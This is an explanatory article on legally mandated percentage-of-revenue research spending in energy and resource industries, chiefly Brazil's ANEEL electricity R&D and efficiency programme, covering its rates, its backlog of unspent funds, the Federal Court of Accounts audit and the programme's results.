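# Mandatory percentage-of-revenue research obligations in energy and resource industries

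## What a revenue-share research obligation is

A revenue-share research obligation is a legal or contractual duty to spend a fixed percentage of revenue on research, or to pay that percentage to a body that will. Governments have placed this duty mainly on electricity companies, oil and gas producers and mines. These businesses either serve customers who cannot choose another network or extract something the state owns, so they need the government's permission to operate. In Brazil, a July 2000 law imposes the duty on electricity companies, and a clause in production contracts imposes it on oil and gas companies. Eastern Canada, Britain, California, New York, Colombia and Chile have tried variants, and some writers on AI policy have proposed a required minimum for AI safety research.

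### The parts of the rule

The sum a company owes is a percentage rate multiplied by a revenue base. The consolidated text of Brazil's electricity law, *Lei nº 9.991, de 24 de julho de 2000* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2000), sets the rate at 0.5% or 1% of net operating revenue, depending on the company's line of business. Net operating revenue is operating revenue minus the deductions allowed by the regulator's accounting rules. Brazil's oil contracts use gross revenue instead. Under the concession contracts, only revenue from highly productive fields counts, according to the oil industry institute IBP (2022).

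With either base, the obligation does not depend on profit. At 1%, a company with revenue of 1 billion reais owes 10 million whether it makes a loss or a record profit. If the base were the research budget instead, a company that closed its laboratory would owe nothing.

Brazil's electricity law divides the money among projects that the companies run themselves, a national science and technology fund (the FNDCT), and the energy ministry, which uses its part for planning studies. The oil contracts reserve a portion for universities and research institutes. A company knows its own technical problems well, but for that reason it tends to pick projects that help itself. A public fund can pay for work that is useful to everyone, but it depends on an earmark (a legal rule that reserves a stream of public revenue for one purpose), which a later government can suspend or rewrite.

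The rule also needs a definition of research. Statisticians mostly use the one in the OECD's *Glossary, Annexes and Complementary Material*, which covers "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to devise new applications of it. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the standard handbook for counting research spending, adds that the activity must be novel, creative, systematic and uncertain in its outcome, and that other people must be able to transfer or reproduce the result. Routine engineering usually fails the uncertainty test, because a utility that replaces old meters with a proven model knows what it will get. ANEEL, Brazil's federal electricity regulator, used a broader definition. Its programme rules, as quoted by auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), allow activities of a "creative or entrepreneurial" nature with a technical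 and scientific basis, including the innovative application of existing knowledge.

Research spending rarely fits financial deadlines, so the rules must cover money that companies have not spent by the due date. A regulator may let this money accumulate with interest, which creates a backlog, or take it away. Between September 2020 and the end of 2025, Brazil's law directed uncommitted research money to an account that holds down electricity prices.

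The last feature of these obligations is a check on compliance. In Brazil's electricity programme, companies choose their projects within ANEEL's guidelines, and ANEEL audits the projects after completion (Castro, Rosental and Moszkowicz, 2020, *20 anos do Programa de P&D da ANEEL*). An audit at that stage can end in a disallowance, meaning that money the company has already spent does not count towards its obligation. It can also overlook results. In the programme's first years, the energy researcher G. M. Jannuzzi objected in *Public Goods and Restructuring of the Brazilian Power Sector* that ANEEL's guidelines let it verify what utilities had spent but not what their programmes had achieved. A quarter of a century later, the federal oil regulator acknowledged much the same fault in its own supervision, listing too much attention to accounts, no analysis of results, and a long lag between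 carrying out a project and inspecting it (ANP, 2025).

### Why governments compelled research

For much of the twentieth century, a single company, often state-owned, generated, transmitted and sold a region's electricity. In the 1990s, governments in many countries separated these activities, opened generation and retail sale to competition, set up independent regulators for the networks and sold state-owned companies to private owners. They aimed to improve efficiency in the short and medium term. Jamasb and Pollitt (2005), in *Deregulation and R&D in Network Industries*, note that policymakers gave little thought to research because they assumed competition and profit would lead companies to do as much of it as the industry needed.

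Research spending fell instead. *Unintended Consequences* (Dooley, 1998) attributed cuts across the industrial countries partly to deregulation. *Why and How to Subsidise Energy R+D* (Jamasb and Pollitt, 2015) cites figures for the European Union in which the electricity supply industry's own research spending fell from €3.77 billion in 1985 to €1.06 billion in 2004, at constant prices, while equipment manufacturers kept theirs at around €7.9 billion. It also cites a study of 70 generating companies in 15 countries between 1990 and 2008, which found that more open markets were associated with lower research spending and that introducing a wholesale market had the most negative effect.

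Economists could already explain the decline in research spending. Much of the benefit of research goes to people who did not pay for it. If one distributor finds a cheaper way to detect failing transformers, its neighbours can copy the method, and the distributor's shareholders collect only part of what the discovery is worth. The results are also uncertain and may take decades. A private owner therefore has reason to spend less on research than would be best for society. The old monopolies were less exposed to this problem, because a company that serves a whole country keeps most of the gains from its own discoveries and can recover the cost through its prices. *Liberalisation and R&D in network industries* (Jamasb and Pollitt, 2008) concluded that the existing literature on industrial organisation could have predicted the decline.

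It is harder to establish how much of the decline was a loss. Jamasb and Pollitt declined to say whether spending had become too low or had been too high under the monopolies, and they reported that research productivity appeared to have improved. They worried, however, that research spending had fallen much faster than the industry's other costs, and that basic research might not recover. Liberalisation probably accounts for much of the fall in company spending, but it cannot account for all of the fall in public spending. The European figures begin before most of the reforms, and the British government's energy research budget was already shrinking by 1980, a decade before Britain privatised its electricity industry.

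In "Research Support for the Power Industry" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1998), M. Granger Morgan and Susan Tierney proposed a law requiring every company in the energy networks to invest in basic technology research as an ordinary cost of doing business. Companies could choose where to invest, or pay into a fund for federal research agencies to allocate. Morgan and Tierney reported that American electricity and gas companies had cut their basic research by two-thirds between 1995 and 1996, while spending more on development projects with nearer returns. They doubted that a tax credit would be enough to reverse this, or that Congress would sustain long-term research through annual budgets, where interest groups compete for the same money.

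Wherever governments have adopted such a rule, it has shared two features with that plan. Every supplier must pay, so none can undercut the others by dropping research, and the charge is small. Morgan and Tierney calculated that 0.033 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than 0.5% of the average delivered price, would raise about a billion dollars a year. They expected the money to displace little of the research companies already did, because the required work would be too basic and too far from the market for companies to have funded it anyway. That expectation depends heavily on a narrow definition of eligible research.

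Governments could also require research as a condition of a concession, a contract by which the state lets a company run a public service or extract a public resource. ANP justifies Brazil's oil clause on the grounds that the constitution makes oil and gas extraction a federal monopoly and that companies owe research spending in return for exploiting a nonrenewable resource. However, a bidder who expects to carry a research duty for decades may offer less for the concession, so a government short of cash has a reason to keep the duty vague.

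### Brazil's reforms as an illustration

Before 1995, state-controlled companies that combined generation, transmission and distribution supplied most of Brazil's electricity, according to the OECD's *Driving Performance at Brazil's Electricity Regulatory Agency*. The economic crisis of the 1980s had left the state heavily indebted, and the government wanted private investors to pay for expansion. Castro and colleagues note that it sold two utilities, Escelsa in July 1995 and Light in May 1996, before a regulator existed. Congress created ANEEL in December 1996, and the agency began work a year later.

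The state companies had supported a common research centre, CEPEL, which handled US$15–25 million a year during the 1980s and 1990s. Jannuzzi reports that once privatisation started, CEPEL lost much of its financing and several of the privatised utilities withdrew from it. The government wrote research clauses into the concession contracts of 1995–98, but they were so general that compliance was hard to verify. Advocacy groups pressed the state of São Paulo for more specific clauses and won some, although the state government resisted because it feared such requirements would lower the price of the companies it was about to sell.

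From 1998 ANEEL enforced a rule that utilities spend at least 1% of revenue on energy efficiency and research combined, with only a small part set aside for research. In the 1998/99 round, the utilities' research projects came to about US$6.9 million, well below what CEPEL alone had once received, and 92% of the money went to work with short-term direct benefits for the utilities. None of the projects concerned renewable energy. A fixed percentage was easier to enforce than a general promise in a contract, but at that level it did not replace the research funding that privatisation had removed.

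Staff at the energy ministry and ANEEL had meanwhile designed a more durable instrument, which Congress enacted in July 2000. The duty now rested on statute, not only on individual contracts. Legislators honoured some existing agreements by exempting, until January 2006, generating companies whose concession contracts had no research clause. Jannuzzi (2005), in *Power sector reforms in Brazil and its impacts on energy efficiency*, judged that reform had interrupted and cut energy research, and that the new rules and the public fund had helped to maintain the national effort.

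### Four forms, and who pays

Brazil's arrangement is one of four that governments have used:

- In Brazil and eastern Canada, companies must spend the money.
- In Britain, network companies may spend on innovation and recover most of the cost from customers; under a scheme that began in 2005, Jamasb and Pollitt report, distributors could recover up to 90% of such spending, within a ceiling of 1% of turnover.
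- In California and New York, customers pay a charge on their bills and a public agency spends the proceeds.
- In Colombia and Chile, the state reserves for science part of the royalties that mining or oil companies pay it.

The company that must fund the research may not bear the cost. Electricity networks charge a regulated tariff, a price that a public authority sets or caps because customers can't switch to a rival network. If the authority lets a company recover a required cost through that price, economists call this pass-through. Brazil's electricity companies recover their research spending this way. The TCU classes the money among the charges that consumers pay in their tariffs to finance public policies, which gives those consumers a claim to some of the benefit. An oil company selling at the world price can't pass the cost on to its customers, so the cost falls on its owners or,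 if the company bid less for the field because of the obligation, on the state.

The additionality of a research obligation is the research that would not have happened without it. Compliance alone is a poor guide to additionality, because a company may already spend enough to meet the rule. Suppose a company owes 10 million a year. If it would have spent 8 million on eligible research anyway, the rule adds 2 million, but if it would have spent 12 million, the rule adds nothing. Jannuzzi saw this problem in ANEEL's first efficiency programmes, where utilities counted spending to reduce theft and unmetered consumption towards their 1%, although any profit-seeking company would want to collect payment for the electricity it delivers.

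Relabelling makes the accounts even less reliable. A company relabels when it counts as research something it would have done anyway, or something that is not research at all, such as a routine equipment purchase under a new project name. Some Brazilian utilities did the equivalent with efficiency spending, recording improvements to their own buildings as programmes for customers. In self-dealing, a related practice, the research may be genuine, but the company directs the money to its own units, its affiliates or problems that matter only to it. Letting companies choose their projects encourages both practices, and an auditor who looks only at invoices will have trouble detecting either.

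The TCU audited Brazil's electricity programme between October 2020 and April 2021. It examined whether companies and public bodies had collected and used the money, whether those in charge managed it efficiently, whether the public could see the projects, and whether anyone had evaluated the policy. Similar questions apply to every country that has tried such a rule: whether the money was spent and on what, who gained from it, and what made the rule last or fail.

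## Brazil's electricity companies: the spending rule and their compliance

Brazil's electricity companies owed about R$1.66 billion for research in 2019, according to figures they declared to ANEEL, which the TCU later compiled. They could spend about R$655 million on their own projects and had to pay the rest to the national science fund and the energy ministry. The research rate for distributors depends on how the law divides their required spending between research and energy efficiency, and Congress has changed that division more than once.

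### Rates and exemptions

Distributors, which run the local networks that deliver electricity to homes and businesses, must put a total of 1% of net operating revenue towards research and programmes that help customers use less electricity. In the version of the law that the Câmara dos Deputados had approved by 2007, the permanent rule gave 0.75% to research and 0.25% to efficiency programmes, but a temporary clause set both at 0.50% until the end of 2010. Congress later extended the clause. At the time of the TCU's audit, the research rate was due to rise to 0.75% in January 2023.

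In January 2025 Congress dropped the larger research share and, through Law 15,103, made 0.50% for research and 0.50% for efficiency the permanent rule. These rates apply in 2026. The current text from the Câmara dos Deputados does not show which split applied in 2023 and 2024. The equal split cuts a distributor's research obligation by a third compared with the permanent rule of 2000. Distributors spend 80% of the efficiency money themselves and pay 20% to Procel, the national energy conservation programme. Cooperatives that sell less than 500 gigawatt-hours a year are exempt.

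Generators and transmission companies, which own the high-voltage lines, owe 1% of revenue, all of it for research. Since 2002 the law has exempted companies that generate exclusively from wind, solar, biomass, small hydroelectric plants or qualified cogeneration (producing electricity and useful heat together). ANEEL's programme rules (2023) also exclude electricity that a company generates for its own use.

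| Type of company | Research | Efficiency | Research money the company runs itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.20% |
| Generator, unless exempt | 1.00% | none | 0.40% |
| Transmission company | 1.00% | none | 0.40% |

*Minimum rates in 2026, as a share of net operating revenue.*

The exemption covers a growing part of the industry. Wind and solar plants made up 63% of the generating capacity that entered operation in 2025, based on figures in ANEEL's annual management report, the *Relatório de Gestão*. If nothing had changed, the research base would have shrunk relative to the electricity system. The Ministério de Minas e Energia's *Lei nº 15.269, de 24 de novembro de 2025* (2025) ends the exemption for wind and solar projects that apply for authorisation from 1 January 2026. Older projects keep it, as do biomass, small hydro and cogeneration. The government vetoed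 other changes to the research law in the same bill, including some new research and efficiency obligations, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

### Three destinations for the research money

Since a 2004 amendment, 40% of the research money has gone to the science fund (FNDCT), 40% to the companies' own projects and 20% to the energy ministry. Companies therefore control much less than the headline rate. A distributor with net operating revenue of R$10 billion owes R$100 million, half for efficiency and half for research. Of the R$50 million for research, it pays R$20 million to the FNDCT and R$10 million to the ministry, which leaves R$20 million, or 0.2% of revenue, for projects it chooses. The government has spent very little of the fund's and ministry's shares on electricity research.

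A company can spend its 40% without running projects itself. In 2015 Congress allowed companies linked to the energy ministry to use the money for the contributions they already owed to CEPEL, the research centre that the state utilities had once supported. A 2021 amendment lets any generator, transmission company or distributor give any or all of its share to electricity research institutions that ANEEL recognises. This is a simple way to comply, and it gives a laboratory steadier funding than separate projects do. But it may add little research if the company would have made the contribution anyway. The TCU found no adequate check on whether the companies were paying their CEPEL contributions with this money.

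### From accounting entry to recognised project

The company must pay the public shares in cash by the fifth working day of the second month after it books the revenue. If it pays late, it owes interest of 1% a month, a 2% fine and an adjustment for inflation.

The company keeps the share it manages itself until it has a project to spend it on, so this money doesn't pass through a government account. As the company books revenue, it records the required percentage as a liability in a research account, which is only an entry in its books.

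From the following month, the unspent balance grows at the Selic, the central bank's benchmark interest rate. ANEEL first deducts what the company has already spent on unfinished projects. The interest is added to the sum the company must spend on research, and none of it goes to the state or to customers. A company that delays can invest the cash in the meantime, but the added interest roughly offsets what a safe investment would have earned. Delay is therefore not very profitable, but the interest alone doesn't force a company to start a project.

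A company registers each project in ANEEL's database and starts it without prior approval. Several companies may share a project. The research institutions that receive the money must be Brazilian and recognised by the science ministry. ANEEL's 2023 rules exclude projects that consist only of routine engineering, staff training, feasibility studies, data collection, equipment purchases or integrating existing software. They also exclude work that a network company's concession contract requires and customers already pay for, unless it includes real research.

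When a project ends, the company submits a final report and an audit of the project's accounts. Under the procedure the TCU examined, ANEEL's staff then scored the project from 1 to 5 for originality, applicability, relevance and reasonableness of cost. If the final score was below 3, ANEEL disallowed some of the spending. The spending it accepted counted towards the company's obligation, and the disallowed part was supposed to go back to the research account. ANEEL's reviews ran far behind schedule, so a company could wait years to learn the outcome. Since the law changed in 2021, money from rejected projects has gone towards lowering electricity prices instead.

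A company that buys all of another takes over its whole obligation, and after a partial sale both companies remain bound. When a concession ends and the company has a balance but no projects under way, it may ask ANEEL for permission to pay the balance into the FNDCT. A company may also spend early and offset the amount against later obligations.

For most of the programme's history, the main cost of leaving research money unspent was the interest. In 2016 ANEEL added a limit, making a company liable to penalties if its research account on 31 December held more than it had been obliged to invest over the previous 24 months. A company that owed R$10 million a year could therefore hold up to R$20 million. It could stay two years behind indefinitely if it spent about as much each year as it newly owed. ANEEL gave companies 48 months to bring their accumulated interest within the limit, and required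 them to work off at least a quarter of it each year.

### How the backlog grew

The audit that led to the TCU's Decision 2,674/2021 covered R$14.6 billion in research money due between 2011 and 2019, according to the TCU's summary. On the company-run share, companies owed R$4.77 billion over the nine years and spent R$5.25 billion, R$484 million more than the minimum. But at the end of 2019 their accounts still showed R$3.1 billion to invest. About R$1.4 billion of this was within the 24-month limit, and the other R$1.7 billion was overdue.

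Companies spent less than they owed in five of the nine years, and by the end of 2017 they were R$68 million short in total. Nearly all their extra spending came in 2018 and 2019, when they spent R$552 million more than those two years required. The timing suggests that the 2016 penalties had some effect, since companies were then partway through the 48 months they had to clear their interest. The audit did not test this, however, and stressed that the total balance still had not fallen by the end of 2019.

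ANEEL's internal auditors had already warned of the problem. In 2019 they found that 36% of companies were in default on their research spending and 76% held more accumulated interest than the rules allowed. They put the total at R$2.1 billion. At least 40% of companies must therefore have met the spending requirement but exceeded the interest limit. Spending the annual minimum was not enough for a company with an old balance, because the balance kept growing.

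The TCU's annual figures allow a rough check on how much it grew, and why. The accounts held R$1,444 million at the end of 2014. Over the next five years companies incurred R$2,947 million in new obligations and spent R$3,358 million. If nothing else had affected the accounts, the balance at the end of 2019 would have been R$1,034 million:

1,444 + 2,947 − 3,358 ≈ 1,034

The books showed R$3,096 million, so R$2,062 million came from somewhere else. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for each year, which is the change in the balance minus new obligations plus spending.

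| Year | Due | Spent | Balance at year end | Growth that due and spent do not explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 513 | 461 | 1,865 | 369 |
| 2016 | 513 | 469 | 2,105 | 196 |
| 2017 | 598 | 553 | 2,865 | 715 |
| 2018 | 667 | 871 | 3,046 | 385 |
| 2019 | 655 | 1,003 | 3,096 | 398 |

*R$ million, rounded. Calculated from the TCU's figures.*

The auditors blamed low spending in the programme's early years and the interest that then built up at high Selic rates. The early shortfall was large. Based on the 2014 balance, companies would have entered 2011 with about R$1.5 billion unspent if no interest had accrued in between. With interest, the figure would be lower.

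Interest probably explains much of the later growth too, but it can't explain all of it. The Selic peaked at 14.25% in 2015 and 2016 and fell sharply afterwards. Even at 14.25% in all five years, interest on the average balance would have been about R$1.7 billion, well short of R$2.06 billion. In 2017, the unexplained growth equalled 34% of the opening balance, more than twice the highest Selic rate of the period, and the audit gives no reason for the jump.

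Disallowed costs could explain some of the difference, because they add to the account after the company has reported the spending. Corrections to earlier returns could also contribute, as could companies deducting project spending from their balance in a later year than they spent the money. The published tables do not list any of these separately, or interest itself.

This gap in the accounts makes it hard to judge the companies' compliance. If most of the growth was interest, the companies largely carried out the research that their 2011–2019 revenue required, and the backlog was old debt plus interest. If disallowances were a large part of the growth, ANEEL did not count some of the R$5.25 billion in reported spending as research, and compliance was worse than the annual totals suggest.

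The audit reports that companies had yet to invest R$3.1 billion of the R$8.3 billion they should have invested. This comparison also calls for caution, because the R$8.3 billion includes debts from before 2011 and the interest on them. The auditors calculated that total by adding what companies spent in the nine years to what remained to be invested at the end. Only R$4.77 billion of it arose from revenue earned during the period, so the comparison does not show that companies ignored more than a third of their current obligations.

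Still, R$1.7 billion was overdue, and customers had in general already paid for the missing work through their tariffs.

### Payments that nobody verified

The public shares also depended on the companies' own declarations. A company calculated what it owed, entered the figure in an online system and paid. ANEEL, the energy ministry and Finep, the federal agency that runs the science fund, kept separate records. None of them checked the payments against the required percentage of revenue or compared what a company had declared to one body with what it had declared to another.

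ANEEL told the auditors that the law had not given it the power to collect this money. The ministry replied that it had neither the means nor the legal authority to check the calculation, and it knew of no company on the federal register of debtors for failing to pay. Finep listed companies in arrears, but it relied on the amounts that companies had declared themselves, so a company could have understated its revenue, paid the declared sum in full and stayed off the lists.

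The TCU compared the companies' declarations with Treasury records for 2016–2019. Companies had declared R$1,225 million due to the ministry, but the Treasury had recorded only R$969.2 million. Nobody could show that the remaining R$255.8 million, about a fifth of the amount declared, had arrived.

The ministry's shortfall may have come partly from the way the Treasury recorded the payments. The Treasury's records showed a proportionally similar shortfall for the science fund. For both recipients, receipts were close to the declared amount in 2016 and about a quarter below it in each of the next three years. But when Finep consulted a different collection system, it found that the science fund had received R$2,574 million, more than the R$2,450 million due. No comparable second set of figures settled the matter for the ministry, and the auditors treated the gap as a sign of possible underpayment.

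Checks on the company-run share were no stronger. Companies reported the balances in their own research accounts, and ANEEL inspected only some of them. The auditors drew a random sample of 60 project files from the 310 that ANEEL had made available. ANEEL had disallowed some spending in 14 of the 60, but the auditors could not establish how, or whether, the money had returned to the company's account. This weakens the penalty, because a disallowance costs a company nothing if it can leave the disallowed sum off its balance.

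ANEEL had only twelve staff to evaluate research projects, handle appeals and run the efficiency programme. They tracked around 6,000 projects, worth R$7.6 billion in total, in an Excel spreadsheet. ANEEL agreed that this was not ideal and said it had been developing a proper system since 2018.

### The regional minimum

The law also requires at least 30% of research funds to support projects at institutions in the North, Northeast and Centre-West, which have fewer established research centres than the South and Southeast. This requirement covers all three shares, but the auditors found no procedure for enforcing it on the company-run projects.

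In March 2021 ANEEL's public database showed that 21.44% of project spending had gone to the three regions, a little over two-thirds of the minimum. ANEEL had acknowledged in a 2020 study of possible reforms that companies were still not observing the rule. Part of the difficulty was that the law applied the target to the companies' combined spending rather than to each company, so a utility in São Paulo could work only with nearby universities and leave others to make up the difference.

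Since October 2023, ANEEL has required each company to direct a minimum share of its project money to institutions in the North, Northeast and Centre-West. The minimum is 40% for companies headquartered in those regions and 30% for companies in the South and Southeast. Distributors with a market of less than 1,000 gigawatt-hours a year and generators that sell less than that are exempt. The higher rate for local companies can offset some of these exemptions. Contributions to CEPEL and other recognised research institutions are not subject to the minimum, so a company could also avoid it by contributing to them instead of running its own projects.

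### Enforcement since the audit

In November 2021 the TCU ordered ANEEL to report within 180 days on an inspection campaign already under way. It also recommended that ANEEL, the two ministries and the science fund set up a routine for verifying payments, and that ANEEL consider the advantages of examining projects before companies carry them out. The TCU issued no separate order on the R$1.7 billion because ANEEL was already taking steps to reduce the backlog.

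The main step was to apply the price-relief rule to the backlog. ANEEL calculated what each company had to hand over from its old uncommitted balances and set monthly payments from April to December 2021. This was stricter for the companies than the old system, since they could no longer keep idle research money in their accounts. It also makes later balances a poor measure of compliance, because a company could clear its backlog without doing any of the overdue research.

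Under the 2023 rules, companies can still be penalised for any irregularity, in line with ANEEL's 2019 general resolution on sanctions. The Ministério de Minas e Energia's law of November 2025 limits each fine to 3% of a company's turnover over the previous 12 months. That limit is far above the annual project obligation of 0.2% or 0.4% of net revenue, so ANEEL can legally make default cost more than compliance. It is less clear whether ANEEL has the resources to enforce the rules. According to its management report, a budget freeze in 2025 forced it to cut inspections, shorten its opening hours and reduce its contracted workforce. These cuts affected its supervision of the whole electricity sector. They came just before the price-relief rule expired, and since January 2026 companies have again been able to keep their uncommitted research money.

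## What Brazil's electricity research and efficiency projects produced

Brazil's electricity companies have used their share of the research money to fund thousands of papers, more than 1,600 postgraduate degrees and just over 300 patents and similar registrations. In its innovation plan for 2024–2028, ANEEL credits the programme with a range of scientific and technical results but calls the programme's record on innovation timid. ANEEL uses "innovation" to mean putting goods and services on the market and creating value for society.

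### Papers, degrees and patents

ANEEL supplied most of the figures on output, which vary with the period covered and the definition used. In December 2020 its staff reported results for the previous 12 years, which the TCU repeated in its audit. An ANEEL director gave slightly lower numbers in the preface to *Programa de P&D da ANEEL*, a 2020 evaluation by Castro, Cassiolato and colleagues. The TCU's auditors took a third count from ANEEL's public database.

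| Count | What it covers | Papers | Postgraduate training | Patents and similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANEEL staff, 2020 | Previous 12 years | About 4,900, including technical papers | 1,637 degrees and diplomas | 345 applications |
| ANEEL director's preface, 2020 | Projects already carried out | About 4,800 | More than 1,500 people | More than 300 patents and registrations |
| ANEEL database, from the audit | About 4,200 approved projects | Not given | Not given | 325 patents and licences granted |

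The three counts are close, but they all rest on ANEEL's own data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If companies applied for 345 registrations and received 325, as the last column suggests, nearly every application succeeded, which would be surprising for patents. The totals probably include software, which is easier to register. ANEEL's staff also credited the projects with reducing or mitigating 1,550 environmental and social impacts, but this count does not reflect the size of those impacts.

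The number of projects is also uncertain. ANEEL approved 3,615 projects worth R$1.68 billion in the rounds from 1998/99 to 2006/07. From 2008 to 2020, companies registered another 1,936 that they intended to carry out, with planned spending of R$7.02 billion. These add up to about 5,550 projects and R$8.7 billion, but ANEEL's spreadsheet listed about 6,000 projects worth R$7.6 billion. The values may differ partly because the 2008–2020 figure is planned spending.

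Dividing the R$7.6 billion by the 325 patents and licences gives a cost of R$23 million each, but much of that money was for projects that were still running and had not had time to produce a patent. The 946 projects since 2008 that ANEEL listed as completed were worth R$1.16 billion. Dividing that by the 345 applications gives R$3.4 million each, about a seventh of the first figure. This second figure is probably too low, because some of the applications may have come from older projects. ANEEL's list may also have left out projects that had finished but were still waiting for review, since companies reported spending R$5.25 billion between 2011 and 2019.

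Even an exact cost per patent would be a poor measure of value. A better way to schedule repairs may save a distributor's customers a lot of money without being patentable, and a patented device may never sell. Some utilities interviewed for Castro and colleagues' study said that keeping a patent in force earned them little and added cost and paperwork. Companies could also improve the ratio by filing more applications. The auditors made a narrower argument from the count. Since there was about one patent or licence for every 13 approved projects, they argued that intellectual property could not justify keeping the results of all the others from the public.

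### Scores, delays and two indicators

Until 2007 ANEEL reviewed every proposal before work began. Companies submitted proposals once a year, far more than ANEEL approved. In 2008 it began evaluating most projects only after they finished. It told the auditors that the earlier reviews had taken a lot of staff time without showing whether the policy worked, because nobody had properly measured the results.

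ANEEL's own review of the programme in 2019 found that the four scoring criteria (originality, applicability, relevance and reasonableness of cost) favoured academic performance over practical results. Reviewers also assessed each project separately, so the scores did not show whether a company's research as a whole was making progress.

ANEEL was supposed to complete each review within 120 days. In the TCU's sample of 60 files, completed reviews took an average of 891 days, or nearly two and a half years. Even the fastest took 148 days. In the slowest case, the company delivered its documents in November 2013 and heard from ANEEL in May 2020. The average excludes projects still awaiting review, so the typical wait may have been longer.

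A score that arrives years late is of little use to the people who did the research, who may have left the company by then. The company may also have already started similar projects with the same faults. Delay also makes the financial risk harder to manage. Castro and colleagues heard that the lack of an initial assessment made companies worry about later disallowances, and the auditors thought this could discourage companies from investing at all.

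In a 2017 review, ANEEL disallowed R$233,692 of spending on one project, then approved the full amount in 2020. When the auditors first examined the file, it did not contain the company's appeal or any other document explaining the change. ANEEL added the documents after the auditors discussed their preliminary findings with it. The auditors treated this as an isolated case and found no general pattern of serious irregularities. ANEEL had also corrected its earlier reliance on a single official, who had carried out 88% of the reviews.

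ANEEL had only two indicators for judging the programme as a whole. The first was the share of projects completed in a year whose products had gone into use, either inside the company or elsewhere. It counted a tool adopted by one department the same as one that spread across the industry. The second was the share of projects registered in a year that belonged to the last stages of development, which were refining a prototype for production, making a first batch, or bringing a product to market. Because this indicator reflected what companies planned at registration, it could rise even if no products reached customers. The TCU considered the two inadequate and recommended a broader set.

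### Whose problems the projects solved

The auditors also reviewed the project titles and found ten that did not seem directly related to the programme's aims. One project was for a remote call centre. Another, at the Norte Fluminense thermal power station, was for a pilot plant to make bricks, roof tiles and mortar from the sludge and sand left by water and sewage treatment. Others concerned a single login system, automatic updates to customer records, a green building and a way to value sociocultural projects. The auditors thought these projects solved particular companies' internal problems and did little for the electricity sector. They did not consider the projects illegal, but saw room to encourage more relevant work.

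Project titles are weak evidence, however. The same list includes a project to reduce failures in distribution transformers at Coelba, the distributor in the state of Bahia. Every distributor has transformers, so a successful method could help the whole industry. The brick project might have had wider uses too, since many industrial plants must dispose of sludge. The auditors did not assess the work behind the ten titles, and ten examples out of thousands can't show how common the problem was. Castro and colleagues provide better evidence, having found in interviews that companies prioritized internal problems and took a short-term view.

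Other companies also had limited access to the results because ANEEL generally did not publish the final reports. It argued that it had to protect intellectual property, since some projects had led to patent applications. The TCU accepted that reports on those projects might need restrictions but found no reason to withhold the rest. Researchers did not share their data either, so another team might have to pay to collect it again. The auditors cited CNPq, Brazil's national research council, as a better model. Its funding calls encourage researchers to share results and data, and applicants to one 2021 call could request a five-year restriction if they expected to seek a patent.

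Electricity customers are entitled to part of the income when a company sells technology developed in the programme. ANEEL added up the amounts companies declared without checking them, so there was no reliable record of how much customers received. Equipment suppliers told Castro and colleagues that they had to give up intellectual property developed in the projects, which left them little reason to take part. That may be one cause of the programme's weak commercial record, because a utility that invents a better sensor usually needs a manufacturer to produce and sell it.

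### Strategic calls

Since 2008 ANEEL has been able to use strategic calls to direct some of the money towards problems that the whole sector shares. It chooses a subject, usually after inviting other bodies such as the energy and science ministries, the grid operator and the national development bank to take part. It then asks companies for proposals. Participation is voluntary, but companies that join must submit their plans for assessment before they start. Several companies often work together on one project.

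Electric cars add to demand and require new charging equipment, so they affect many parts of the power system. A distributor acting alone might study only the effect on its own lines. A call such as the 2018 one on electric mobility can bring together companies that face different parts of the problem, and their proposals can be compared before they commit customers' money. Earlier calls covered solar power in 2011 and energy storage in 2016.

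The TCU described the calls as good practice because they brought back an initial assessment, concentrated money on important subjects, encouraged cooperation and made companies less likely to spend the money on purely internal problems. It also repeated ANEEL's claim that research spending rose well above the legal minimum in the years when companies carried out the solar, storage and mobility projects.

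The annual figures only partly support that claim. Companies spent R$147 million more than they owed in 2012, the year after the solar call, but R$90 million less in 2013. In 2017, the year after the storage call, they were R$45 million short. The large excess came in 2018 and 2019, when the storage and mobility calls could have contributed. But companies were also under pressure to clear their backlogs in those years, and the totals don't show how much of the excess came from each cause. Higher spending also wouldn't prove that the projects were more useful than those companies chose for themselves.

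ANEEL has kept the strategic calls under its newer rules. If it rejects a proposal, the company can still carry out the work as an ordinary project, so rejection does not necessarily prevent weak research. A 2024 call covers hydrogen, from production to use in the electricity sector, according to a presentation by Ferraz.

### Evaluations the companies paid for

Castro and colleagues' study is the broadest evaluation of the programme that the auditors used. About 30 researchers from GESEL and RedeSist, an electricity research group and a research network at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, examined projects from 2008 to 2015. They carried out more than 110 interviews with utilities, suppliers, universities, public bodies, funders and consumer groups, and mapped which institutions had worked together.

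The study was itself a project in ANEEL's research programme. Five company groups supported it (EDP, CPFL, Energisa, AES Brasil and Enel), and executives from three of them praise the book on its cover. The TCU regarded this arrangement as good practice because the programme's own money was used to evaluate it. The arrangement also meant that companies with an interest in the findings helped pay for them.

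Companies prefer simpler rules, so their complaints about bureaucracy need support from elsewhere. The finding that they favoured short-term internal problems is more persuasive because it reflects badly on them. Interviewees also described companies passing over more innovative projects, universities and companies working to different timetables, and prototypes that never became products. Interviews are good for discovering such obstacles, but they can't establish how much of the research would have happened without the obligation.

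Programme money also funded a report on technological prospects by CGEE, a Brazilian centre for strategic studies. The report set out which technologies mattered most for the sector's development and where Brazil might build or absorb expertise. ANEEL used it to choose and rank subjects for strategic calls, so it served mainly to guide future spending rather than to test whether past spending had worked. In a separate report on improving the programme, CGEE, like Castro and colleagues, considered the indicators insufficient.

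### The efficiency programme

Efficiency projects should be easier to assess than research. A distributor can measure how much electricity a hospital uses before and after its lighting is replaced, adjusting for any change in opening hours or equipment. A benefit-cost test compares the price of the new lights with the cost of supplying the electricity they save. Savings during peak demand are worth more because they can postpone spending on power stations and lines.

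Yet the TCU found no evaluation of whether the programme had achieved its main long-term purpose. By 2021 Congress had four times postponed a planned cut in the share of the distributors' money that went to efficiency. The energy ministry said it had expected a market for efficiency services to develop by the first deadline, at the end of 2005, but that the market had needed more investment. The ministry could not show the auditors how the additional money had affected that market.

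ANEEL said that the programme, in its early years, had expanded the supply of efficient equipment and of companies that plan and install efficiency measures, and that its projects had reached low-income households, businesses and public buildings. But ANEEL admitted that it had concentrated on approving proposals in this period, and that nobody had properly assessed or measured the results. Low-income customers could have gained a good deal from lower bills, but their participation does not show how much electricity they saved.

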